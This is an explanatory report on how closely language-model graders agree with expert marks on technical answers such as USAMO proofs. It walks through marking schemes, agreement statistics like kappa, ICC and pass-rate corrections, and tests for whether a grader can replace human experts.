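# How closely language-model graders agree with expert ratings of technical reasoning, and which settings change that agreement

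## How a model grader scores a technical answer

A model grader is a large language model (LLM) that marks answers, also called an LLM judge, an autograder or an autorater. It receives a question and an answer, usually with material to mark against, and returns a score, a pass or fail, or a choice between two answers. This report covers technical answers with many steps: mathematical proofs, scientific derivations and research code. Experts used to mark such work by hand, and researchers still judge graders against expert marks. But expert marking is slow and expensive, and AI developers want large numbers of scores to compare and train models.

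Whether a model grader can stand in for an expert depends on how closely their scores agree. That agreement depends on the model's input and instructions as well as the model itself. The same proof can go from 3 points out of 7 to 6 if the model is given different information or if its instructions change what counts as a serious error.

### The parts of a grader, on one olympiad problem

The task in Problem 2 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a proof contest for high-school students, is to prove that a polynomial P has a nonreal root. P has degree n, real coefficients, no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term. For some k smaller than n, every polynomial of degree k that divides P has at least one coefficient equal to zero.

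*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) includes the problem with a solution and a 7-point marking scheme. The paper introduces ProofBench, a set of 435 model-written proofs with expert scores. The reference solution, a full correct solution that the grader may see, assumes for contradiction that all the roots are real. Any k + 1 of the roots give a smaller polynomial that meets the same conditions, so it is enough to treat the case n = k + 1. Write P(x) = (x + r₁)(x + r₂)…(x + rₙ), up to a constant. Dividing out one factor at a time gives n quotients of degree k, each with at least one zero coefficient. The leading and constant coefficients are nonzero, which leaves n − 2 places for the zero. By the pigeonhole principle, two of the n quotients, say those that omit the first and second factors respectively, have a zero coefficient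 at the same power xᵐ.

Let Q be the result of dividing P by both factors, and let b and c be the coefficients of xᵐ and xᵐ⁻¹ in Q. The two zeros give r₁b + c = 0 and r₂b + c = 0. Since r₁ and r₂ differ, b and c must both be zero. This completes the proof, because a polynomial with two neighbouring zero coefficients cannot have roots that are all real and distinct. That lemma follows from either Rolle's theorem or Descartes' rule of signs.

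A rubric is a set of written criteria for scoring an answer, and a marking scheme is a rubric for one particular problem. The scheme for this problem gives 1 point for the reduction to n = k + 1, 2 for the pigeonhole step, 2 for the neighbouring zeros and 2 for the lemma. It also caps the score at 6 for a proof that never justifies the reduction, 5 for one with a flawed lemma, and 3 for one that stops after the pigeonhole step. A proof loses 1 point for a minor gap, such as not using the fact that r₁ and r₂ differ, and gets no points for merely stating a theorem.

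Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, a study of graders on high-school exam answers, write the grader as a function:

(score, rationale) = M(problem, reference solution with rubric, student's answer)

Here M is the model. The formula leaves several choices open, including what reference material the grader receives, if any, and how it should use that material. Ma and colleagues ran graders with the reference solution, with the marking scheme, with both, and with neither. Their flexible prompt puts mathematical validity first and treats the scheme as advice, so a proof of the lemma by a third route can earn the same 2 points. Their strict prompt requires the grader to follow the scheme.

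The score also depends on the output scale. ProofBench uses whole numbers from 0 to 7. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on olympiad-level benchmarks, limits its proof grader to four scores: 7 (correct), 6 (almost), 1 (partial) and 0 (incorrect). A proof worth 3 on the ProofBench scale would have to be scored 0, 1 or 6 on this one.

Many users want a verdict rather than a score, so they set a pass mark and count an answer as correct if it scores at or above that mark. A model can score the same proof differently on different runs, so users may run it several times and apply a consensus rule to the results. Suppose five runs give 3, 3, 6, 3 and 6. The median and the majority score are both 3, and the mean is 4.2. With a pass mark of 6, the proof fails under all three rules, but it would pass if only one run had to reach the mark.

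### Final answer, single step or whole solution

Graders also differ in what they mark. The narrowest kind compares only the final answer with a reference answer, which gives the correct result without the reasoning. Luong and colleagues built one alongside their proof grader, and it is instructed in its prompt not to grade the steps. Under its rules for matching results, 1/2 equals 0.5, the order of a set's elements doesn't matter, and "all real numbers except −4" matches the same set in interval notation. It fails any answer that has no clear final result.

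A grader that checks only the final answer has nothing to check on USAMO Problem 2, because the question already states the conclusion. Even when a problem has a final answer, a correct answer can accompany a bad proof. One problem in the same paper asks for every strictly increasing function g, taking all real values, that satisfies g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. A model tried only functions of the form ax + b, found g(x) = 5x and correctly declared it the unique solution. A final-answer grader would pass this response, but it would earn little or no credit in a proof contest because the model never ruled out functions of any other form.

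A step-level grader gives a verdict on each step, which shows where an argument goes wrong. Human experts produce the same kind of label. Mao and colleagues had experts mark individual steps as well as give a total. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had experts mark models' attempts at the whole 2025 USAMO and record the first wrong or badly explained piece of reasoning in each. But an attempted proof can be incomplete even when every step in it is correct, for example if it stops after the pigeonhole step.

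A grader of whole solutions must check the steps given, notice any that are missing, and decide how much credit incomplete work deserves. Some of this requires judgement, such as deciding whether a claim has enough justification. Luong and colleagues cite both this judgement and the need to record partial progress as reasons to score proofs on a finer scale than right or wrong.

### Where the expert ratings come from

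An expert rating is the score a qualified person gives the same answer. That score also depends on a procedure, which starts with someone writing the marking scheme.

Chen (2025), in *Guidance for problem captains*, describes how people grade the US Ersatz Math Olympiad. Each problem has a "captain", who solves or at least attempts it, lists the milestones and likely errors in each known approach, and tests the draft marking scheme on randomly chosen papers. The scheme isn't meant to cover everything, so the captain decides how to score unusual papers to keep their treatment consistent. By tradition, graders treat a problem as either essentially solved (5 to 7 points) or not solved (0 to 2), and scores of 3 and 4 are rare. As a result, points often don't simply add up. For example, each half of a two-part problem may be worth 2 points, while both together are worth 7.

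The ProofBench scheme for Problem 2 is different because it has four items whose points simply add up to 7. Ma and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft the ProofBench schemes from the reference solutions. Their experts judged about 85% of the schemes reasonable and of high quality, but said that additive scoring fits poorly with real contest rubrics. A proof that stops after the pigeonhole step gets 3 under this scheme, but a marker in the stricter American tradition that Chen describes might well give it 2 or less. The expert's score therefore depends on the scheme, and a grader using another one could give a different score without misreading the mathematics.

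Once there is a marking scheme, the usual safeguards are qualified markers, a calibration round, double marking and discussion. The five ProofBench markers had experience at the level of national olympiads or the Putnam, the North American undergraduate contest. Two of them first scored 108 proofs independently, discussed their disagreements and settled the rules for the rest. In the final set, 41% of the proofs had two markers, whose scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. When the scores differed by more than that, the markers had to discuss the proof and agree at least on its band: 0 for incorrect, 1 to 3 for partial progress, 4 to 6 for nearly complete, 7 for fully correct.

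Petrov and colleagues used four judges, each of whom had been on a national International Mathematical Olympiad team or reached the last stage of selection for one. The judges wrote their own marking schemes because the USAMO publishes none. They practised on three problems from the previous year, and two of them marked each solution independently. On Problem 2, nine of the eleven models averaged 0.0 points over four attempts.

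In the ProofBench procedure, markers could consult an AI-generated judgement before settling on a score, which may have pulled some of the human ratings towards the AI's judgement. Mao and colleagues ran a smaller but cleaner check, in which a second evaluator marked 50 student answers again without seeing the first marks. The two scores matched exactly for 82% of the answers and never differed by two points. These were school exam answers, which are probably easier to mark consistently than olympiad proofs. Still, both studies suggest that careful markers commonly differ by one point but not by three.

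### How a 3 becomes a 6

An invented answer to Problem 2 assumes that all the roots are real, justifies the reduction to n = k + 1, and carries out the pigeonhole step correctly. It then ends: "So two of the quotients lack the same power of x. By Descartes' rule of signs this is impossible when the roots are all real and distinct, and therefore P has a nonreal root."

That ending is accurate, since the situation is impossible and Descartes' rule does help to prove it. But the answer omits the derivation of the two neighbouring zeros and the proof of the lemma, which make up most of the remaining work. The table compares a marker who applies the scheme with a lenient grader, one that tends to score above the experts.

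| Item in the scheme | Points available | Marker applying the scheme | Lenient grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction to n = k + 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pigeonhole step | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Two neighbouring zeros | 2 | 0 | 2 ("implied") |
| Lemma on real roots | 2 | 0 | 2 ("cites Descartes") |
| Limits and deductions | | at most 3: stops after pigeonhole | −1: minor gap |
| Score | 7 | 3 | 6 |

Both columns use the same scheme, and the arithmetic is right in each. The scores differ only because one column classifies the missing half of the proof as a minor gap. The cap is meant for cases like this, and it limits the score to 3 even if a marker wants to give a point or two for mentioning Descartes.

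Without the marking scheme, the grader has no cap to apply, and a 6 is easier to reach. In that condition, Ma and colleagues gave graders general guidelines that reserve 5 and 6 for a proof that is "overall valid and reaches the correct conclusion" with only minor issues. The invented answer reaches the correct conclusion, but only because the problem statement supplied it.

Real graders make this mistake. When the same researchers examined 50 proofs that their best grader had scored well away from the experts, they found that it had treated fatal gaps as missing justification and rewarded proofs whose layout resembled the rubric even though the central claim was false. Luong and colleagues show a similar failure. From A ≥ B and A ≥ C, a model concluded that B ≥ C, which does not follow (10 is larger than both 3 and 7, but 3 is not larger than 7). The expert gave the proof 0 out of 7, while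 the grader went through the faulty step and accepted it. Early graders could be far more generous. Petrov and colleagues gave theirs the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of correct marking, and two of the three still inflated scores, by a factor of up to 22.

A model grader can also score an answer too low. In another case from the Google DeepMind paper, a proof used an approach that the guidelines did not cover and left a necessary condition out of its key lemma. The expert gave the proof 6 because the condition was easy to supply, while the grader judged the lemma false and gave the proof 0.

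How much the difference between the two scores matters depends on the pass mark. The invented answer fails with either score if the pass mark is 7, but if it is 6, the lenient grader passes half a proof as correct.

### Scoring one answer or choosing between two

Instead of scoring one answer at a time, a model grader can look at two answers to the same question and pick the better one. This is called pairwise comparison, and it is often easier than assigning a number, for people as well as models. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026), a survey of grading in law, describes a study in which raters put answers of different levels in order almost perfectly when they compared pairs, but barely did when they scored with a rubric. A model grader also matched the attorneys' orderings more closely when it compared answers than when it used the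 rubric. On US law exams, however, the same survey reports that a pairwise grader given the rubric did about as well as ordinary rubric scoring.

Pairwise comparison doesn't give technical work a mark, which is a problem when the grade matters. If two proofs both stop after the pigeonhole step, a pairwise grader can pick the clearer one, but the winner still deserves a 3. Ranking 16 proofs by comparing every pair also takes 120 comparisons, while scoring them directly takes 16 separate scores. A knockout bracket needs only 15 comparisons, but in the ProofBench experiments both knockout and all-pairs tournaments chose worse proofs than direct scoring with a marking scheme did.

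A pairwise grader may also tend to choose whichever answer comes first. The standard remedy is to run it twice, swapping the answers the second time, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Scoring one answer at a time does not fully remove order effects. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) point out that a rubric with a list of possible scores resembles a multiple-choice question, and found that models tend to choose options at particular positions in the list.

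Pairwise comparison is also where the best-known figure about model graders comes from. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. They collected chat replies from six models to 80 two-part questions, on subjects from travel writing and roleplay to coding and mathematics, and asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, which of two replies was better. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 made the same choice as a person in 85% of cases, and two people made the same choice in 81%. With ties counted, along with verdicts that flipped when the replies changed places, GPT-4's agreement fell to 66%. (Random choice would give 50% on the first measure and 33% on the second.)

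This result is useful for comparing chatbots, but it is little evidence of whether a grader can tell a correct proof from a broken one. The people in the study were stating a preference, and they could prefer a reply for its clarity or helpfulness even if it contained an error. When the researchers showed participants a GPT-4 judgement that differed from their own choice, the participants were willing to change their minds in 34% of cases, whereas whether r₁b + c = 0 does not depend on anyone's opinion. Many of the comparisons were also easy, and agreement rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap in quality between the two chatbots widened. Experts marking proofs often have a harder task, because they must find one fatal gap in a polished argument. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), a study of exam marking, also distinguishes choosing a preferred answer from assigning points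 against defined criteria.

The best reason for caution comes from a small test in the 2023 paper. On ten mathematics questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. In at least one case, it could solve the problem when asked separately, but the answers it was grading misled it. Telling it to work out its own solution before grading cut the failures to 6. Having it solve the problem in a separate run, then adding that solution to the grading prompt as a reference, cut them to 3. Twenty trials with a model from 2023 can't settle much, but only the prompt changed between these tests.

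## What the agreement statistics measure and what they hide

In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4's agreement with people changed with how ties were treated. Comparisons between graders and experts depend just as much on how agreement is calculated. At least eight statistics are commonly used to summarize how well two lists of marks agree, and a grader can do well on one and no better than chance on another.

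### Pass or fail: one hundred answers

Suppose experts mark 100 answers and pass 30. A model grader marks the same answers and passes 36, including 26 that the experts passed.

| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 26 | 10 | 36 |
| Grader fails | 4 | 60 | 64 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of answers that get the same verdict from both:

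percent agreement = (26 + 60) / 100 = 0.86

That sounds high, but a grader that failed every answer without reading it would get 0.70, because the experts failed 70. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance. It compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with pₑ, the agreement that two markers would reach if they kept their own pass rates but gave out verdicts at random:

kappa = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

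Here both markers would pass an answer by chance 0.36 × 0.30 = 10.8% of the time, and both would fail it 0.64 × 0.70 = 44.8% of the time. That makes pₑ 0.556 and kappa 0.304 / 0.444, or about 0.68. For the grader that fails everything, pₑ and pₒ are both 0.70, so kappa is 0.

Real graders sometimes give every response the same label and still reach high agreement. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a study of models that predict risk, a grader agreed with the researchers on 102 of 105 responses about whether a description was faithful. It had labelled all 105 faithful, so it missed the three inaccurate ones. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) had a similar problem. Its grading pipeline reached 96% agreement on a sample in which almost every citation was real, so a grader that always answered "real" could have done as well. The researchers therefore labelled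 another 150 citations, with more fabricated ones among them, and found that 12 of the 60 citations the grader called fabricated were not.

Macro F1 measures how well the grader handles each verdict, giving a rare verdict as much weight as a common one. For passes, precision is the share of the grader's passes that the experts also passed (26 of 36), and recall is the share of the experts' passes that the grader found (26 of 30). F1 combines the two:

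F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 for passes and the F1 for fails. In the example these are 0.79 and 0.90, which average 0.84. The grader that fails everything gets 0 and 0.82, an average of 0.41.

When bad answers are rare, the share of them that a grader catches may matter more than any overall figure. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could identify faulty items in BLiMP, a grammar benchmark with 5.5% faulty items. Several models agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of items, slightly more than a panel of five people did. But they found only 9% to 20% of the faulty items, while a single person found 47%.

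Kappa also has a weakness, because it changes with the share of answers that experts pass. Suppose the grader from the example moves to a harder set of problems, where experts pass only 5% of answers, and still passes 26 of every 30 good answers and fails 60 of every 70 bad ones. Percent agreement stays at 0.86, but kappa drops from 0.68 to 0.33. On the scale that many papers borrow from Landis and Koch (1977), the grader's agreement falls from "substantial" to "fair". Kappas from two benchmarks are therefore hard to compare unless the benchmarks have similar pass rates.

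Kappa stops being informative when nearly all scores fall in one category. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal summaries, reports a kappa of −0.11 on one such criterion, even though 78.6% of scores matched exactly and the rest were one point apart. Kappa was negative because the agreement expected by chance was slightly higher than the agreement observed. For similar reasons, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa and reports PABAK and Gwet's AC1 instead. These statistics can make a poor grader look good. With two possible verdicts, PABAK is 2pₒ − 1, where pₒ is the observed agreement, so a grader that fails every answer scores 0.40 if the experts fail 70% of them.

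Publishing the four counts is better because readers can calculate all these statistics from them. *CheckerBench* (2026), a benchmark for code-analysis tools, does this for six checks of 100 items each. In one check the counts are 21, 3, 2 and 74, which give 95% agreement and a kappa of 0.86.

### Scores on a scale

Proof marks from 0 to 7 need statistics that take the size of an error into account. Let g be the grader's score for an answer, e the expert's score, and n the number of answers:

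mean absolute error = (1/n) Σ |g − e|

leniency = (1/n) Σ (g − e)

share within one point = (number of answers with |g − e| ≤ 1) / n

Mean absolute error is the average size of a grader's errors, regardless of direction. Leniency is the average signed error, so scores that are too high and too low can cancel out. A grader that gives half the proofs 3 points too many and the other half 3 too few has a mean absolute error of 3 and a leniency of 0.

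The share of scores within one point of the expert rating is harder to interpret without knowing how many levels the scale has. On a three-level scale, a grader that always chose the middle level would be within one point every time. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used a five-level scale to score the structure of proposed laws. Its grader matched the combined expert score exactly on 66.7% of answers and was within one point on 98.5%. The paper also reports a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.84. This statistic is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared difference between the grader's and experts' scores to the average squared difference expected by chance.

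Rank correlation measures whether the grader puts answers in the same order as the expert. The usual version, Spearman's ρ, replaces each score with its rank. If d is the difference between an answer's two ranks, and there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

If a grader scores every answer 2 points higher than an expert does, its scores still have a perfect rank correlation with the expert's. They also have a perfect Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the scores follow a straight line. Both correlations can hide disagreement about the size of differences. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a grader's scores had a rank correlation of 0.77 with a person's, but the grader's gap between raw and refined code was 2.8 times as large as the person's. The study had one human rater and 20 pairs of programs, so it isn't clear whether the grader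 or the person was wrong.

The intraclass correlation is stricter because constant shifts lower it. ICC(2,1) is the share of score variation that comes from real differences between answers:

ICC(2,1) = answer variance / (answer variance + rater variance + residual variance)

Rater variance comes from some markers being harsher than others, and residual variance is whatever remains. The "2" means that the raters stand for a wider pool of possible raters, and the "1" that the figure describes one rater's score, not an average. With n answers and k raters, the estimate is

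ICC(2,1) = (A − E) / (A + (k − 1)E + k(R − E)/n)

where A, R and E are the mean squares for answers, raters and residuals in a two-way analysis of variance.

ICC depends on which answers are in the sample because its formula includes the answer variance. In the invented scores below, the grader makes the same errors on two sets of six proofs.

| | Proof 1 | Proof 2 | Proof 3 | Proof 4 | Proof 5 | Proof 6 | ICC(2,1) |
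|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied set, expert | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | |
| Varied set, grader | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 0.95 |
| Similar set, expert | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | |
| Similar set, grader | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 0.55 |

Both sets have a mean absolute error of 0.67, zero leniency and every score within one point. The residual mean square is also 0.4 in both. But the mean square for answers is 13 in the varied set and only 1.2 in the similar one, so the same errors make up a much larger share of the variation in the similar set. Correlations are lower there for the same reason. A grader will therefore look better on a benchmark that mixes hopeless proofs with perfect ones than on one made up of near misses.

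### Single answers and system averages

Researchers can compute any of these statistics on single answers or on the average scores of whole AI systems, and the two can differ widely. Suppose three systems each produce four proofs:

| System | Expert scores | Expert average | Grader scores | Grader average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 2, 0, 2 | 1 | 2, 0, 2, 0 | 1 |
| B | 2, 4, 2, 4 | 3 | 4, 2, 4, 2 | 3 |
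| C | 4, 6, 4, 6 | 5 | 6, 4, 6, 4 | 5 |

The system-level correlation is 1 because the grader's errors cancel when each system's scores are averaged. But the grader is off by 2 points on every proof, and within each system it gives the worse proofs higher scores. The Pearson correlation across all twelve proofs is 0.45, and it comes entirely from differences between systems.

This grader would be fine for ranking systems on a leaderboard as long as its errors kept cancelling out. It would be harmful for choosing the best of several proofs or for rewarding a model during training, since both depend on individual scores. Luong and colleagues report agreement at both levels for their olympiad proof grader. A system-level figure also has only one data point per system, however many answers were graded. With three systems, a grader that ranked them at random would get the order right one time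 in six.

### Correcting a pass rate

In the hundred-answer example, the grader's pass rate is 36% and the experts' is 30%. If the grader goes on to mark thousands of answers that no expert sees, its known error rates can be used to correct the total. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that it passes, 26/30 or 0.867. Specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails, 60/70 or 0.857. If the true pass rate is θ, the grader's pass rate p should be

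p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = 0.217 / 0.724 = 0.30

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and several papers since late 2025 have recommended it for model graders. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, point out that an uncorrected pass rate tends to be too high for weak systems and too low for strong ones. For the grader in the example, the error changes from too high to too low at a true pass rate of about 52%. The grader also shrinks a true 10-point gap between two systems to about 7 points.

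*Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the target failure rate instead of the measured one. If a developer wants a true failure rate of at most 20%, the equivalent limit on the rate measured with this grader is about 28%, because the grader fails some good answers and passes some bad ones.

The correction still requires expert marking, because the grader's error rates come from expert marks and are uncertain. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that extra grader verdicts cannot remove this uncertainty. If sensitivity and specificity come from the 100 answers in the example, the corrected 30% has a 95% margin of about ±9.4 points, even with unlimited grader verdicts. Counting the experts' passes in those 100 answers gives a margin of ±9.0 points, so the correction doesn't improve precision for this grader and pass rate.

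Lee and colleagues find that the correction beats expert marks alone only if the grader is accurate enough, and that a true pass rate near one half helps. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, a set of human votes between chatbot replies, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini met the requirement on AlpacaEval, another chatbot benchmark.

The correction is more attractive if the same error rates can be reused for many systems. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that this requires the grader to be equally accurate on every system's answers. That is a strong assumption when some systems write more convincing wrong proofs than others. Suppose the grader's specificity is 0.857 on one system but 0.70 on a second, whose errors are better disguised. If the second system's true pass rate is 30%, the grader will pass 47% of its answers, and correcting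 with the first system's error rates will give an estimate of 45%.

The main alternative, prediction-powered inference, adds the average difference between expert and grader verdicts to the grader's pass rate, which means subtracting 6 points in the example. If the grader passes 70% of a new batch, this method estimates a true pass rate of 64%, while the Rogan–Gladen correction estimates 77%. Lee and colleagues show that this method gives a wrong estimate when the true pass rate of the new answers differs from that of the answers the experts marked. The remedy is to have experts mark a sample from each new system, which costs more but avoids assuming that the grader's error rates stay the same.

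*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends randomly selecting the answers that experts score and keeping them separate from any used to tune the grader. It advises using the expert scores alone or improving the grader if the squared correlation between grader and expert scores is below about 0.2. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes collecting more expert scores for the kinds of answer where the grader's scores predict them poorly.

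### Tests for replacing an expert

A kappa of 0.68 doesn't tell a researcher whether to stop paying experts. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a procedure with a yes-or-no result. At least three people mark the same random sample, usually of 50 to 100 items, and the grader marks it too. The steps are:

1. Leave out one person. For each item, measure how closely the grader's mark matches those of the remaining people, and how closely the left-out person's mark does. For pass-or-fail verdicts, this is the share of the others who gave the same verdict. For numerical scores, it is the root mean squared difference.
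2. Find the share of items on which the grader is at least as close as the person, and the share on which the person is at least as close as the grader. Ties count towards both.
3. Use a paired t-test to check whether the grader's share is greater than the person's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the cost of human marking, and the paper sets it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
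4. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests.
5. Accept the grader if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose three experts give a proof 3, 3 and 4, and the grader gives it 3. If the third expert is left out, the grader wins because it matches the other two exactly, while the third expert is a point away from them. If either of the other experts is left out, the result is a tie because the grader gave the same score as that expert.

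Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. No model passed on MT-Bench or on SummEval, a set of scored summaries, when the prompt had no worked examples. Results also varied within a dataset of skin lesion images, where the models passed on colour but struggled with shape. None of the datasets consists of proofs or derivations.

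The allowance for experts is generous. With a large enough sample, a grader can pass if it is at least as close as the expert to the other experts' marks on 70% of items, even when the expert is at least as close as the grader on 85%. The test also treats those marks as the truth. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the paper proves that an ideal grader would always return the majority verdict. If all three experts overlook a missing condition in a lemma, a grader that catches it scores worse than they do on that proof.

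This test requires the same people to mark every item, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly samples items, takes at least three human marks for each, and replaces one human mark with the grader's. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that allows for several markers. By default, a grader passes if the test can rule out a rise of more than 10% in disagreement. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, graders passed in 71 of 201 combinations with the default prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each. Both tests in their standard form need three people per item, so neither could be used on the ProofBench or USAMO marks, which came from one or two markers per proof.

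Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, test whether a grader blends in with a group of people. They had three annotators score 1,994 short answers against reference answers, and gave the same task to 54 models. A model first had to reach a Pearson correlation of 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 did. The second step uses kappa, because a grader can correlate well with people while being consistently too harsh. It compares the model's average kappa with the three annotators against their kappas with each other:

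z = (model's average kappa − average human-human kappa) / standard deviation of the human-human kappas

The average kappa between human raters was 0.801. A model counts as "human-like" if its z is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if its z is above 1. Of the 54 models, 23 were human-like and 4 were super-consistent.

The test's weak point is the standard deviation, because three people give only three kappas, one for each pair. If these are 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81, a grader with a kappa of 0.78 has a z of −2.4 and fails. If one pair agrees less well and the kappas are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, a grader with a kappa of 0.72 just passes. The test can therefore be easier to pass when the people are less consistent with each other.

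Han and colleagues say that super-consistent graders might be more reliable than people or might be oversimplifying. Consistency alone doesn't show which is true. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 graders and found that a grader can give nearly the same verdicts on every run and still strongly favour whichever answer is in a particular position.

### When few answers have two expert marks

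These comparisons all depend on how well experts agree with each other, and the evidence for that is often thin. In *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026), two people checked 100 automatically generated workflows between them, but only 22 got a verdict from both. They agreed on 20 of the 22, for a kappa of 0.82. The grader's kappa was similar, at 0.88 with one person and 0.80 with the other, but 22 shared workflows are too few to establish human-level performance. A single extra disagreement between the two people would have lowered their kappa by about 0.09, more than the gap between their kappa and either of the grader's. The 95% interval for their percent agreement runs from about 72% to 97%.

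A small set of items scored by several experts can also be unrepresentative. In *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026), four experts scored the same six counselling sessions. Their scores were within one point in 94% of comparisons, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.24. On other double-marked sessions from the same collection, the intraclass correlation was between 0.77 and 0.85. Alpha was low because the six sessions were too similar in quality, as with the similar proofs above. Using 0.24 as the human standard would have meant accepting a very poor grader.

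*Vintage Code, Modern Judges* (Fandina, Amram and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for validating graders with sparse expert marks, using old programming languages such as COBOL, where specialists are scarce. Where more double marking is possible, it should cover a random sample that spans the full range of quality, and any paper reporting the results should give an interval for expert-expert agreement as well as for the grader's agreement with experts.

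### Expert-expert agreement as a ceiling

Many papers treat the agreement between experts as the most that a grader can achieve. *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian university entrance exams, calls the kappa of 0.82 between its two reviewers the "practical ceiling". Its grader agreed less with each reviewer, with kappas of 0.69 and 0.64. The comparison is useful because the grader and both reviewers marked the same 200 items.

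But when experts make independent mistakes, a grader can agree with them more often than they agree with each other, so expert-expert agreement is not an upper limit on grader-expert agreement. Suppose two experts judge whether proofs are correct, and each is independently right 80% of the time. They will agree with each other on 68% of proofs, while a perfect grader will agree with either of them on 80%.

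The comparison is also unfair if the grader is scored against a pooled verdict and the experts only against each other. The majority of three such experts is right about 90% of the time. A fourth expert, no better than the rest, would agree with that majority on 74% of proofs, while any two experts agree on 68%, so the fourth would seem to outperform them. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) reports both kinds of comparison for one grader. Its weighted kappa was 0.73 with the majority of four people, higher than for any two of them. With each person separately it was 0.53 to 0.58, close to the human average of 0.53. *JARVIS-Bench* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.91 between its grader and a majority vote and 0.86 between individuals, a difference that pooling could also explain. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) deals with this by holding one person out and scoring both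 that person and the grader against everyone else.

High agreement between experts may also come from shared habits or a shared marking scheme, so the choice of experts matters. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one grader with two groups that had scored the same 1,600 summaries. The grader's scores had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. Both groups' average scores were reliable, so correcting statistically for noisy marking would not have revealed the difference. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that the criteria for many items can validly be read in several ways, which a single agreed score hides. The USAMO proof that stops after the pigeonhole step is one such item, for which more than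 one score is defensible.

A grader that agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other may still make different kinds of mistakes than they do. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a grader checked whether meeting summaries covered the required facts. Its kappas with two people were 0.76 and 0.71, within the human range. But on facts where the two people agreed with each other, it was too lenient 18 times and too strict only twice. Such mostly lenient errors inflate the pass rate, and grading more answers doesn't remove that bias.

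## Side-by-side comparisons on mathematical proofs and worked solutions

The most direct test of a model grader is to have it score the same answers as experts. Six studies published between June 2025 and October 2026 did this for mathematics, and their results are hard to reconcile. One grader agreed with olympiad medallists on whether a proof was good enough in 48 of 50 cases, while others differed from the expert score by two points or more on at least a quarter of school exam answers. Some graders scored answers too high and others too low. The results differ partly because the researchers summarized the scores in different ways, and partly because of other differences between the studies that are harder to separate.

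### Averages over thirty problems, and verdicts on one proof

IMO-ProofBench, which Luong and colleagues published in November 2025, has 60 olympiad problems, half of them basic and half advanced. Experts scored one proof of each problem from each of 14 public models, 840 proofs in all. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the same proofs, using a reference solution and marking guidelines for each problem. The models' average scores from Gemini and from the experts had a correlation of 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. For 170 internal systems that Google developed while preparing for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the correlation on the advanced problems was 0.87.

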